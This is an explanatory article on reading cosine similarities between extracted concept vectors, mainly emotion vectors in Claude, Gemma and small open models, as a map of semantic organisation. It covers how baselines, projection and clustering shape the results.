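# Cosine similarity between concept directions as a map of a language model's semantic organisation

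## Concept directions, cosine similarity and the idea of a semantic map

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, which researchers with access to the model can read while it runs. From these lists they can extract a vector for a concept such as fear, which is a single list of numbers that gives a direction in a space of many dimensions. They can do the same for anxiety, joy and sadness, and then compare every pair of directions, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Many researchers read the resulting table as a map of how the model organises meaning, with related concepts close together and contrary ones far apart. The fullest studies of such maps concern emotions, and most of them date from 2026.

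### Activations, layers and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a fixed table. Each layer in turn reads a token's vector, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) explains that because layers add to the residual stream, information from early layers survives into later ones in modified form. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

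An activation is the state of the residual stream at one layer for one token. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recorded activations from Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 46 layers. Each activation was a list of 4,608 numbers, and a ten-token sentence produces 460 of them. The word "bank" starts from the same vector in every text, but some layers later its activation differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans. Activations depend on context, which is the main reason to look for concepts in them and not only in the table of starting vectors.

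A single one of the 4,608 numbers seldom stands for anything recognisable. The field's working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that an activation reaches further along this direction the more strongly the concept is present. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* writes an activation $h$ as

$$h = b + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k$$

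where $b$ is the same for every text, each $v$ is a direction of length 1, and each $\alpha$ is the amount of that direction in the activation. To estimate the amount, a researcher subtracts $b$ and takes the dot product with $v$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products). To change the amount, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$ while the model runs, an intervention that goes by the name of steering. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 papers from 2025 that use the hypothesis's name, against two from 2022, and they object that much of this work assumes the hypothesis without testing it. The strong version, on which every concept is a direction, fails: some models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version, on which some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, so Lee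 and colleagues ask that each claim specify its model, layer, concept and data. There is even some question of whether it is one hypothesis, since *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family whose members differ over which representations count as the same.

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* takes the directions $v$ in the formula to be nearly at right angles to one another. A human concept can correspond to several of these directions at once, and two concepts that share some of them can have a cosine above 0. If each concept had its own single direction, every pair would have a cosine of about 0, and the cosines would not show which concepts are related. Suppose that fear combines the directions for unpleasantness, agitation and present danger in equal parts, while anxiety combines those for unpleasantness, agitation and uncertainty in equal parts.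 If these four directions are at right angles, the cosine between fear and anxiety is 2/3, because they share two of their three directions.

A space of more than a thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions, as Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, so lack of room does not explain why the directions for fear and anxiety overlap. They explain overlap with an idea from older work on neural networks by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart: when related concepts share part of their representation, what the network learns about one carries over to the other. Another view is that concepts overlap by chance because the model packs in more of them than it has dimensions, but this would not easily explain the pattern if cosines followed meaning across many pairs.

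### The cosine and what it leaves out

A concept vector is a vector in activation space that researchers extract to stand for a concept, most often by averaging activations over texts about it and subtracting a baseline average. Where its length does not matter, the usual term is concept direction. For two concept vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

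Two dimensions are enough for an example. Take the invented vectors fear = (−3, 4), anxiety = (−8, 6), joy = (4, 3) and sadness = (−3, −4). The dot product of fear and anxiety is (−3)(−8) + (4)(6) = 48. Their lengths are 5 and 10, so the cosine is 48/50 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For joy and sadness the same steps give −24/25 = −0.96, about 164 degrees. All the pairs together make up the cosine matrix:

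| | Fear | Anxiety | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1 | 0.96 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.96 | 1 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Joy | 0 | −0.28 | 1 | −0.96 |
| Sadness | −0.28 | 0 | −0.96 | 1 |

The table is symmetric and its diagonal is always 1, so four concepts give six distinct cosines and a hundred give 4,950.

Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so those lengths do not affect the result. Anxiety is twice as long as fear in this example, and shrinking it to (−4, 3) would not change the table. The straight-line distance between fear and anxiety, however, would fall from 5.4 units to 1.4. A cosine matrix therefore cannot distinguish a weak concept from a strong one that points the same way. If a model represented irritation as a weaker version of rage along a single direction, the two would have a cosine of exactly 1. The cosine also depends on the baseline, which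 sets where the arrows start, and it weights every dimension of the activation space equally, which some researchers dispute.

### Three readings of the map

The claim examined here is that the table of cosines among fear, anxiety, joy, sadness and other concepts recovers how people organise those concepts. Some readings of this claim are much stronger than others.

The weakest claim is that a model's concept vectors have a particular arrangement, with fear near anxiety and joy opposed to sadness. Any set of vectors yields a cosine matrix, so the arrangement is interesting only if it is regular and holds when the texts or the extraction method change. Claiming that it resembles human judgement requires evidence from outside the model. People have to rate how similar the concepts are, and the pairs they rate as similar have to be the pairs with high cosines.

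The claim that the model uses the arrangement is a separate one, about what the later layers do. Being able to read a concept off the activations does not show that the output depends on it, and an angle between fear and anxiety could likewise be present in the activations without affecting the output. If the angle does affect the output, pushing an activation along the fear direction should also shift the model's output on anxiety, by an amount that the cosine predicts. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish forming a representation from using it, and complain that the literature often conflates the two.

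In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested each reading separately. They worked mainly with two of Meta's Llama models, of 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and built 32 directions from pairs of opposites such as beautiful and ugly, or soft and hard. To find the arrangement, they measured the cosines between these directions. To test resemblance, they compared the cosines with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States had rated 360 words on the same 32 scales. To test use, they pushed the activation of a word such as "piano" towards beautiful and recorded whether the model became more likely to describe a piano as soft. They report positive results on all three tests. One test could have failed without the others. For example, the cosines would still have matched the survey if pushing the activations had had no effect.

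### From rating scales to word vectors

The idea that meanings occupy a space, where nearer meanings are more similar, is older than language models. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) used it to build the semantic differential, a method for measuring meaning. A participant rates a concept such as "father" on a series of seven-step scales between opposite adjectives, like happy–sad, hard–soft and slow–fast. Each rating is one coordinate of the concept's position in what Osgood and colleagues called semantic space. In one of their main studies, 100 students rated 20 concepts, from "lady" to "tornado", on 50 scales. They then used factor analysis to find a few dimensions behind the many correlated ratings. According to Kozlowski and colleagues, three dimensions kept recurring in this tradition across many countries: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak)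 and activity (active–passive).

Osgood and colleagues took a point's direction from the origin as the quality of a meaning and its distance from the origin as the intensity. They measured the difference between two concepts by the distance between their points, which reflects both quality and intensity, whereas cosine similarity reflects only quality. They also warned that with factor analysis "you only can get out what you put in". When they asked students for the first adjectives that came to mind, nearly half of the 50 most common were evaluative, which biased the result towards evaluation from the start. The choice of concepts can bias a cosine matrix in the same way. A list made up mostly of clearly pleasant and clearly unpleasant emotions will tend to produce a map dominated by that contrast.

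In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) argued that emotion words can be mapped on two axes: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from sleepy to activated. In his account, the words lie around a circle in the plane of these axes, called the circumplex. Most psychologists at the time treated emotions such as sadness, anxiety and elation as six to twelve independent factors, which in vector terms would put joy and sadness at a right angle rather than as opposites.

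The evidence came partly from sorting tasks. Thirty-six students sorted 28 emotion words into eight categories and arranged the categories around a circle. Russell used the results to calculate an angle for each word, with happy at 7.8 degrees, tense at 92.8, alarmed at 96.5 and sad at 207.5. The cosine of the angle between two words is 0.998 for tense and alarmed, 0.09 for happy and tense, and −0.94 for happy and sad. Another 34 students sorted the words into piles of similar feelings, and Russell scored each pair by how often students put its two words in the same pile. The resulting table of scores is the human counterpart of a cosine matrix. Its best two-dimensional layout was almost the same circle, even though nothing in the table's construction assumed one.

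The choice of axes is partly a matter of convention. Rotating them by 45 degrees makes them run from excitement to depression and from distress to contentment, without changing the angle between any two words. A later circumplex model used this rotation, and *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes the two versions as complementary. The circle is also a coarse summary. Afraid and angry lie close together on it because both are unpleasant and aroused, though few people would confuse them. When 343 students rated their current feelings, the two leading axes accounted for 45.8% of the variance, and when Russell extracted five axes, one of them was specific to anger.

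Word embeddings, which became popular with the program word2vec in 2013, let researchers build a semantic space from text alone, without raters. These programs assign each word one vector based on the words that appear around it. Cosines between the vectors captured similarity of meaning, and subtraction captured relations, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". Results depended on the test, and Lee and colleagues cite one set of embeddings that scored 75% on an early collection of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one. Researchers also built directions such as masculine–feminine and rich–poor. According to Kozlowski and Boutyline, the cosines between these directions reflected cultural associations such as gender bias and markers of class.

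Word vectors differ from the psychologists' maps in how they place opposites. "Happy" and "sad" appear in similar sentences, so vectors that record only shared surroundings should place such antonyms as close together as synonyms. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) calls this problem well documented for word embeddings. Osgood and colleagues had found a similar problem in word-association tests, where "black" most often brings "white" to mind although the words differ in meaning. Word embeddings are also weak on arousal. Hollowell cites earlier work in which valence appeared among their leading axes and arousal did not. If a table shows joy and sadness as opposites, shared surroundings alone do not explain it. The explanation may lie in the model or in how researchers extracted the vectors.

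Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, and compared every pair by cosine similarity. According to Hollowell, the field has used their paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, as its reference point since it appeared in April 2026.

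## How concept vectors are extracted and how the baseline shapes their cosines

Sofroniew and colleagues built each emotion's vector in the usual way, by averaging the model's activations for that emotion and subtracting a baseline. The cosines depend on both the averages and the baseline, so the same activations can make joy and sadness look fairly similar with one baseline and like opposites with another.

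### From stories to averages

Extraction started with a list of 171 words, from "afraid" to "worthless". The list includes many near-synonyms (afraid, frightened, scared, terrified) and some words that not everyone would count as emotions, such as "sleepy", "stubborn" and "safe". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a traveller whose flight is delayed. That makes 1,200 stories per word and 205,200 in all. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through what the character did, sensed and said.

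Every emotion's stories cover the same 100 topics, so the topics' contribution mostly cancels in the subtraction. If the fear stories had been about burglaries and the joy stories about weddings, the cosine between fear and joy would partly have measured the similarity between burglaries and weddings. But using the same topics cannot equalise the details that the model itself adds to stories about an emotion, and details that recur across two emotions can raise their cosine. Sofroniew and colleagues published five sample stories for each of several emotions, and characters wipe their hands on their jeans in two of the "nervous" stories and one of the "desperate" stories.

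The ban on emotion words matters for a similar reason. Without it, the vector for "afraid" could have mostly represented the word "afraid" rather than the emotion. For the Gemma replication, Hollowell had Claude write new stories to the same design. Of the 300 that Hollowell read, all but two clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used the word for it.

The researchers then ran each story through the model and recorded the activations at every layer. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged across the emotion's 1,200 stories. A single activation depends heavily on the current word and its place in the sentence, but averaging removes most of this variation. The remaining random error tends to pull cosines towards 0, because errors in two vectors, such as those for fear and anxiety,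 are unlikely to point in the same direction. Studies with few texts are more susceptible to this effect. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, used ten stories or three prepared passages per emotion and recorded the activation of a single token from each.

### Why the averages need a baseline

The cosines between these averages would all be high, whatever the emotions, because a model's activations tend to point in similar directions for any text. This tendency is called anisotropy. Jeong measured it in four small models by averaging the cosine over all pairs of 20 neutral factual sentences. The average was 0.686 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.808 in SmolLM2 1.7B, 0.845 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.988 in Gemma-3 1B, where two unrelated sentences typically lie about 9 degrees apart. A follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong,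 2026), repeated the measurement on twelve models with sentences such as "Today is Tuesday" and "Paris is the capital of France". The averages ran from 0.491 in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which has no instruction tuning.

To see what these numbers mean, write each activation as $b + x$, where $b$ is the same for every text and $x$ is specific to one. If the specific parts are equally long, and at right angles to $b$ and to one another, the cosine between any two activations is

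$$\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2+\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

This is the share of an activation's squared length that comes from $b$, the part common to all texts. In this simplified picture, the share is about 80% in SmolLM2 and nearly 99% in Gemma-3 1B. A cosine matrix of averages with no baseline subtracted would mostly measure $b$.

Subtracting an average over almost any texts removes $b$. It also removes whatever else those texts have in common, and on this point researchers differ. Some average over neutral texts. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over all the emotions, which gives the grand mean. If $\mu_i$ is the average activation for emotion $i$ and there are $k$ emotions, their vector is

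$$v_i=\mu_i-\bar\mu,\qquad \bar\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mu_j$$

Subtracting a neutral baseline leaves in every vector whatever emotional texts share and neutral texts lack. The grand mean also removes this shared component, so only the differences among the emotions remain.

### Projecting out what varies in neutral text

After this subtraction, Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could still influence how strongly the model's activations pointed along the vectors. As a remedy, they generated neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a prompt that ruled out even pleasantries such as "Great question!". They then computed the principal components of the activations on these dialogues. The first principal component is the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, the second is the axis along which it varies most once the first is accounted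 for, and so on. They took as many components as it needed to explain 50% of the variance, and removed from each emotion vector the part that lay along them. With components $u_1,\dots,u_m$ of length 1, the cleaned vector is

$$v_i'=v_i-\sum_{r=1}^{m}(v_i\cdot u_r)\,u_r$$

After the subtraction has removed what is constant across texts, this projection removes directions along which texts differ for reasons other than emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, thinks these directions most likely encode word frequency, length and formatting, but did not measure what they contain. Such a direction can raise or lower the cosine between two emotion vectors. Suppose the vectors have emotion components of length 1 at right angles to each other, and each also has a component of length 2 along a formatting direction perpendicular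 to both. Their cosine is 0.8 if the formatting components have the same sign and −0.8 if the signs differ. Projecting out the formatting direction makes the cosine 0 in either case.

The effect of this projection varies greatly between models. In Claude, the qualitative findings were the same with and without it. Hollowell reports that in Gemma 2 27B it removed 18% of the variance in the vectors and raised the correlation between their leading axis and human ratings of pleasantness from 0.68 to 0.72. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect in small Qwen 2.5 models. They extracted vectors for eight emotions from human-labelled texts and combined them into a valence direction, the four pleasant emotions minus the four unpleasant ones. They also built a sentiment direction by subtracting the average for negative tweets from the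 average for positive ones. One would expect the two directions to be close, but in the model with half a billion parameters their cosine was only 0.076 before the projection. It rose to 0.717 afterwards.

The cause was a single component that accounted for 99.7% of the variance in neutral text, so differences among the eight emotions along it could be small relative to its range and still outweigh the rest of the vector. Khan and colleagues warn that the projection can also discard information about sentiment, and they kept both versions of every vector. Without both versions, a reader cannot tell whether a near-zero cosine between two such vectors comes from the concepts or from one dominant axis.

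### What the grand mean does to the average cosine

Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so vectors built with the grand mean do too. The same is true after the projection, which removes the same directions from all of them. The squared length of their sum is therefore also zero:

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_i v_i\Big\rVert^2=\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq j}v_i\cdot v_j$$

The first sum on the right is positive, so the second must be negative. In other words, the dot products between different concepts have a negative total, whatever the concepts are and whatever the model. If all $k$ vectors have the same length, we can divide by its square and turn the dot products into cosines. There are $k(k-1)$ terms in the second sum, and their cosines add up to $-k$, so the average cosine is exactly

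$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

That is −0.33 for four concepts, −0.14 for the eight emotions of Khan and colleagues, and −0.006 for 171.

Subtracting the mean across concepts makes the vectors add up to zero, so for any concept vector $v_i$, the others sum to $-v_i$, and the dot product of $v_i$ with that sum is $-\lVert v_i\rVert^2$. Every concept must therefore have a negative cosine with at least one other concept in the set. Because the subtraction guarantees these negative cosines, their presence is not evidence that the model represents opposites. The evidence is in which pairs are negative, since the arithmetic doesn't require joy to be opposed to sadness rather than to excitement. In a set of four concepts, much of a strongly negative cosine may come from the subtraction, but with 171 concepts the subtraction forces only a tiny negative average, so a strongly negative cosine for a particular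 pair has to come from the activations.

The average cosine among $k$ vectors cannot be below $-1/(k-1)$, because the squared length of the sum of their unit vectors cannot be negative. Real vectors differ in length, and their average cosine is usually above this minimum because one long vector can balance many short ones that point the other way. For example, one vector of length 4 can balance four vectors of length 1 that point in the opposite direction, and the average cosine among the five is then +0.2.

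This complicates the common use of average cosine to measure how well a model separates concepts. In the follow-up study, Jeong subtracted the grand mean of 21 categories and chose the layer in each model where their average cosine was lowest, reasoning that the emotions are most distinct there. The lowest possible average for 21 vectors is −0.05, and any layer where the centred vectors are equally long reaches it, even if half of them are almost identical to one another. The criterion therefore favours layers where the vectors have similar lengths, which are not necessarily the layers that best distinguish the emotions.

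### Four emotions seen from different baselines

An invented example shows what the baseline does to individual pairs. Suppose that the average activation for an emotion has three coordinates, for valence, arousal and the emotional content that all emotion texts share, and that neutral text lies at the origin:

- fear (−2, 2, 4)
- anxiety (−2, 1, 4)
- joy (3, 1, 4)
- sadness (−2, −2, 4)

The neutral baseline subtracts nothing from the vectors. Joy and sadness have opposite valence and arousal, which contribute −6 and −2 to their dot product, but their shared content contributes +16. The total is 8, and dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives a cosine of 0.32.

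The grand mean of the four is (−0.75, 0.5, 4). Subtracting it removes the shared content and leaves fear (−1.25, 1.5, 0), anxiety (−1.25, 0.5, 0), joy (3.75, 0.5, 0) and sadness (−1.25, −2.5, 0). The cosine between joy and sadness is now −0.56. Without joy, the grand mean is (−2, 0.33, 4). The three remaining emotions all have a valence of −2, so subtracting this mean removes valence too and leaves only arousal, with fear and anxiety above the mean and sadness below it.

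| Pair | Neutral baseline | Grand mean of all four | Grand mean without joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear–anxiety | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Fear–sadness | 0.67 | −0.40 | −1 |
| Anxiety–sadness | 0.80 | 0.08 | −1 |
| Fear–joy | 0.48 | −0.53 | |
| Anxiety–joy | 0.47 | −0.87 | |
| Joy–sadness | 0.32 | −0.56 | |

The activations are the same in all three columns, but fear and sadness are fairly similar, mildly opposed or exact opposites, depending on the baseline. If the list contained dozens of synonyms for joy, the grand mean would lie close to joy. Fear and sadness would then both be far from the mean in roughly the same direction, so they would be similar again, with a cosine near 0.74.

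Changing the baseline can reorder the cosines as well as lower them. Joy and sadness are the least similar pair with the neutral baseline, but anxiety and joy are the least similar with the grand mean of all four concepts. The six cosines in the grand-mean column average −0.23, rather than the −0.33 that vectors of equal length would give, because the joy vector is almost three times as long as the anxiety vector.

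Anxiety is the emotion closest to the grand mean here, and its cosine with joy changes more than any other in the table when the grand mean replaces the neutral baseline. A concept near the baseline has a short vector, and a small shift in the baseline can greatly change a short vector's direction. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that "troubled", "upset", "distressed" and "bitter" had the shortest vectors. So the average of the 171 words is closer to diffuse unhappiness than to no emotion, and the angles of these mildly unpleasant words would be most sensitive to a change in the word list.

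Hollowell also found that the choice of concepts matters for real vectors. With all 171 emotions, the second-largest axis of variation in Gemma followed human ratings of arousal. Hollowell repeated the analysis with random subsets of 27 emotions, which also re-centred the vectors on each subset's mean. Arousal moved off the second axis in two out of three subsets.

A negative cosine between two vectors built with the grand mean as baseline means that the two concepts differ from the average of the chosen set in mostly opposite ways. Sofroniew and colleagues report a negative cosine for joy and sadness relative to the average of their 171 words. Testing whether joy and sadness also move the activations in opposite directions away from unemotional text requires a neutral baseline. A negative cosine is less likely with that baseline, because the opposed parts of the two vectors have to outweigh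 everything that emotional texts have in common.

Researchers can convert neutral-baseline vectors to grand-mean vectors by subtracting the vectors' average from each one, provided the vectors still have their original lengths. This works because the neutral average cancels. Converting back requires the neutral average, which the grand-mean vectors no longer contain.

### Why the opposites looked alike in small models

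In the first of the two studies, Jeong found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any of the small models. The lowest values were 0.322 for happy and sad (in SmolLM2) and 0.182 for loving and hostile (in the base version of Mistral 7B). Jeong took this as a sign that Anthropic's method does not carry over to small models, and suggested that they may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence. Jeong drew an analogy with children, who experience particular emotions before they form abstract concepts of positive and negative feeling.

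However, the study did not use Anthropic's baseline. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the grand mean, although Jeong describes them as subtracting a neutral baseline. In the runs where the small models wrote stories themselves, Jeong subtracted an average over neutral stories. Jeong gives no subtraction formula for the runs on prepared passages, but their average cosine was between 0.60 and 0.67, which makes a grand mean very unlikely. Twenty vectors that add up to zero can reach such an average only if one or a few of them are many times longer than the rest. Jeong also does not state which runs produced the figures for happy–sad and loving–hostile. They more likely came from the story-writing runs, because the average cosines there were much lower (0.357 against 0.665 in SmolLM2, and 0.439 against 0.597 in Mistral).

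On that assumption, it is possible to estimate what the grand mean would have done. Jeong scaled the vectors to length 1. If 20 such vectors have an average cosine of $\bar c$, the squared length of their mean is

$$q=\frac{1+19\,\bar c}{20}$$

and for two emotions that are about as close to this mean as the others are, subtracting it turns a cosine of $c$ into

$$\frac{c-q}{1-q}$$

In SmolLM2, $q$ is 0.39, and the cosine between happy and sad would fall from 0.32 to about −0.11. In Mistral, $q$ is 0.47, and the cosine between loving and hostile would fall from 0.18 to about −0.53. An average pair would end up at −0.05 in both models. Loving and hostile were therefore clearly opposed compared with other emotions in Mistral, and their cosine was positive because of the baseline. Happy and sad in SmolLM2 were hardly more opposed than an average pair. Jeong may be right that valence is weak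 in some small models, but the evidence is that the happy–sad cosine of 0.32 is so close to SmolLM2's average of 0.36, not that it is above zero.

Jeong considered another explanation for the positive cosines, anisotropy. In SmolLM2, the average cosine was 0.357 for the emotion vectors and 0.808 for the neutral sentences, and Jeong took the gap of 0.451 as confirmation of genuine emotional structure. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the neutral sentences were measured with raw activations, which still contain $b$, while the emotion vectors from the story-writing runs already had a baseline subtracted. A gap would appear even if the model did not distinguish one emotion from another. Subtracting neutral stories should also have removed most of the anisotropy from the emotion vectors, so their cosines more likely stayed positive because of what emotional stories share and neutral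 stories lack, like the 4s in the example above. Random error in the neutral average, which enters all 20 vectors alike, would also raise the cosines.

The follow-up study used the grand mean as the baseline and covered some of the same models, including SmolLM2 and Mistral 7B. With this baseline, every emotion must have a negative cosine with at least one other. Jeong also changed eight details of the story-writing method at once, including the baseline, and the two versions produced nearly uncorrelated maps of the same model. Jeong did not test how much the baseline contributed to this difference.

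### One against the rest, and classifier weights

Other ways of building the vectors differ from the grand-mean method by varying amounts. Khan and colleagues subtracted from each emotion the average of the other seven. This looks like a different baseline for every emotion, but a little algebra shows that it changes only the length of the vectors:

$$\mu_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mu_j=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(\mu_i-\bar\mu)$$

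With eight emotions, subtracting the mean of the other seven gives a vector 8/7 as long as subtracting the grand mean does. The direction is the same, so the cosine matrix is identical. This assumes that every emotion counts equally in the averages, as it did in the study. If a researcher pools all the texts instead, and some emotions have many more texts than others, the baseline moves towards those emotions.

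In directions built from pairs of opposites, like Kozlowski and Boutyline's beautiful–ugly direction, each concept's baseline is its opposite. Happy and sad become the two ends of one direction, so there is no angle between them to measure.

Researchers can also train a linear classifier to recognise the emotions and use its weights as vectors. Because the classifier is trained to tell texts apart, its weights discount directions in which texts about the same emotion vary widely. In the simplest case, the texts scatter around their averages in the same way for every emotion and independently along each coordinate. The best weights are then the differences of means with each coordinate divided by its variance. For example, two emotions with difference-of-means vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. If the variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the weights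 are (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), and their cosine is −0.8.

Both numbers are correct. The first comes from comparing where the averages lie, and the second from comparing which features best identify each emotion. Dividing by variance is closely related to whitening, which some researchers use to rescale the whole activation space before measuring angles. Classifier weights also have a baseline problem. In a classifier that chooses among several emotions, adding the same vector to every emotion's weights changes the cosines but none of the predictions. Fitting the data therefore does not determine the angles, which depend on conventions in the training procedure.

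High accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier's weights represent the emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker felt one of 15 emotions and either expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it chose the right emotion 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated its directions most strongly had little discernible emotional content. The classifier had probably learned peculiarities of its training dialogues, and the angles between its weights would reflect those peculiarities too.

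## Turning a table of cosines into clusters, axes and a picture

Sofroniew and colleagues compared 171 emotion vectors, which gave them 14,535 cosines, too many to read one by one. They therefore reordered the matrix of cosines so that similar words stood together, sorted the words into ten families, found the main axes along which the vectors vary, and plotted the words as points on a page. Hollowell repeated these steps on Gemma 2 27B and tested how stable the results were. All these summaries except the reordering lose or distort some information.

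### Ordering the matrix and listing neighbours

Researchers usually show the matrix as a grid of coloured squares, one for each cosine. The grid looks like noise if the words are in alphabetical order, because similar words such as "afraid" and "terrified" end up far apart. Hierarchical clustering gives a better order. It starts with each word in its own cluster, merges the two most similar clusters, and repeats this until only one is left. The linkage is the rule for measuring how similar two clusters are once either has more than one word. Average linkage takes the mean cosine over all pairs with one word from each cluster. Single linkage takes the highest of these cosines, and complete linkage takes the lowest.

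With the grand mean of the invented vectors for fear, anxiety, joy and sadness as the baseline, fear and anxiety merge first because their cosine, 0.88, is the highest. Sadness has a cosine of −0.40 with fear and 0.08 with anxiety, so its similarity to the pair under average linkage is −0.16. Joy's similarity to the pair is −0.70, and its cosine with sadness is −0.56, so sadness joins the pair next and joy joins last. All three linkages give this order here, but they can differ on larger sets. Single linkage, for instance, can form a long chain of words whose ends have little in common. Sofroniew and colleagues do not say which linkage they used, and Hollowell used average linkage.

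Reordering the table doesn't change any cosine, but the order is partly arbitrary because either half of a merged cluster can come first. Two words at the border between clusters can be adjacent without being similar.

In Claude's matrix, fear was close to anxiety, joy to excitement, and sadness to grief. Emotions of opposite valence had negative cosines. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this pattern and treated it as a sanity check on the vectors.

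In Hollowell's figures for Gemma, the nearest neighbours of "afraid" were "scared" (0.987), "frightened" (0.983) and "terrified" (0.933). "Joyful" was closest to "happy" (0.977), and "compassionate" to "empathetic" (0.965). Near-synonyms are already almost this close before any layer runs. A list of neighbours is the most robust summary of local structure because it needs no decisions about clusters. It should include the cosines as well as the names, since even the nearest neighbour may not be close. "Infatuated" was closest to "aroused", at only 0.548, and none of its other cosines was above 0.28.

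Because the matrix is symmetric, neither it nor any clustering or picture made from it can show a relation that runs in only one direction. Being terrified implies being afraid, but not the reverse, and the cosine of 0.933 does not show which concept is broader. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied this limit in mathematics, where such relations are exact. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. Gangloff extracted vectors for 201 mathematical concepts, using the grand mean as the baseline, and compared them with a graph of which structures include which. The vectors reflected how far apart two structures were in the graph but not which one included the other. The model's activations did contain this information, because a classifier trained on them could determine whether a given object was an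 instance of a given structure.

### Sorting the words into families

K-means divides a set of vectors into k clusters, where the researcher chooses k. It starts with k centres, then repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors, until nothing changes. The result shows which vectors belong together, but not how close they are within a cluster or which clusters are neighbours. K-means also returns k clusters even when there are no gaps between them. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, point out that clustering can distort data even more than a flat picture does, because it typically replaces continuous positions with a few labels.

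Sofroniew and colleagues tried several values of k and published the ten-cluster result, with cluster names chosen by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell also used ten clusters. The table, compiled from the two published lists, shows which Gemma clusters contain the words from each Claude cluster.

| Family in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Words | Families of the same words in Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | Exuberant Joy 20 |
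| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | Hopeful Serenity 9 |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | Compassionate Warmth 7, Hopeful Serenity 7, Low Mood and Depletion 1 |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | Contemptuous Vigilance 6, Exuberant Joy 2, Compassionate Warmth 1 |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | Exuberant Joy 2 |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | Low Mood and Depletion 10, Weary Lethargy 4, Fear and Overwhelm 1 |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | Contemptuous Vigilance 2, Fear and Overwhelm 1 |
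| Hostile Anger | 25 | Hostile Anger 17, Contemptuous Vigilance 7, Guilt and Self-Reproach 1 |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | Fear and Overwhelm 27, Stunned Astonishment 11, Guilt and Self-Reproach 3 |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | Low Mood and Depletion 21, Guilt and Self-Reproach 10, Stunned Astonishment 1 |

Some clusters contain words that don't fit their names. Claude's Fear and Overwhelm cluster includes "amazed", "awestruck" and "puzzled", and its Despair and Shame cluster includes "infatuated". Gemma's Stunned Astonishment cluster also includes "infatuated", apparently only because "aroused" is there too.

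K-means usually starts from random centres, and different starts can produce different partitions. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two partitions agree. It is based on the share of word pairs that both partitions put together or both keep apart, corrected for chance so that 1 means identical partitions and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction is large here because only 12% of all pairs share a family in Hollowell's partition. Two unrelated partitions with families of these sizes would agree on 79% of pairs, nearly all of which both would keep apart.

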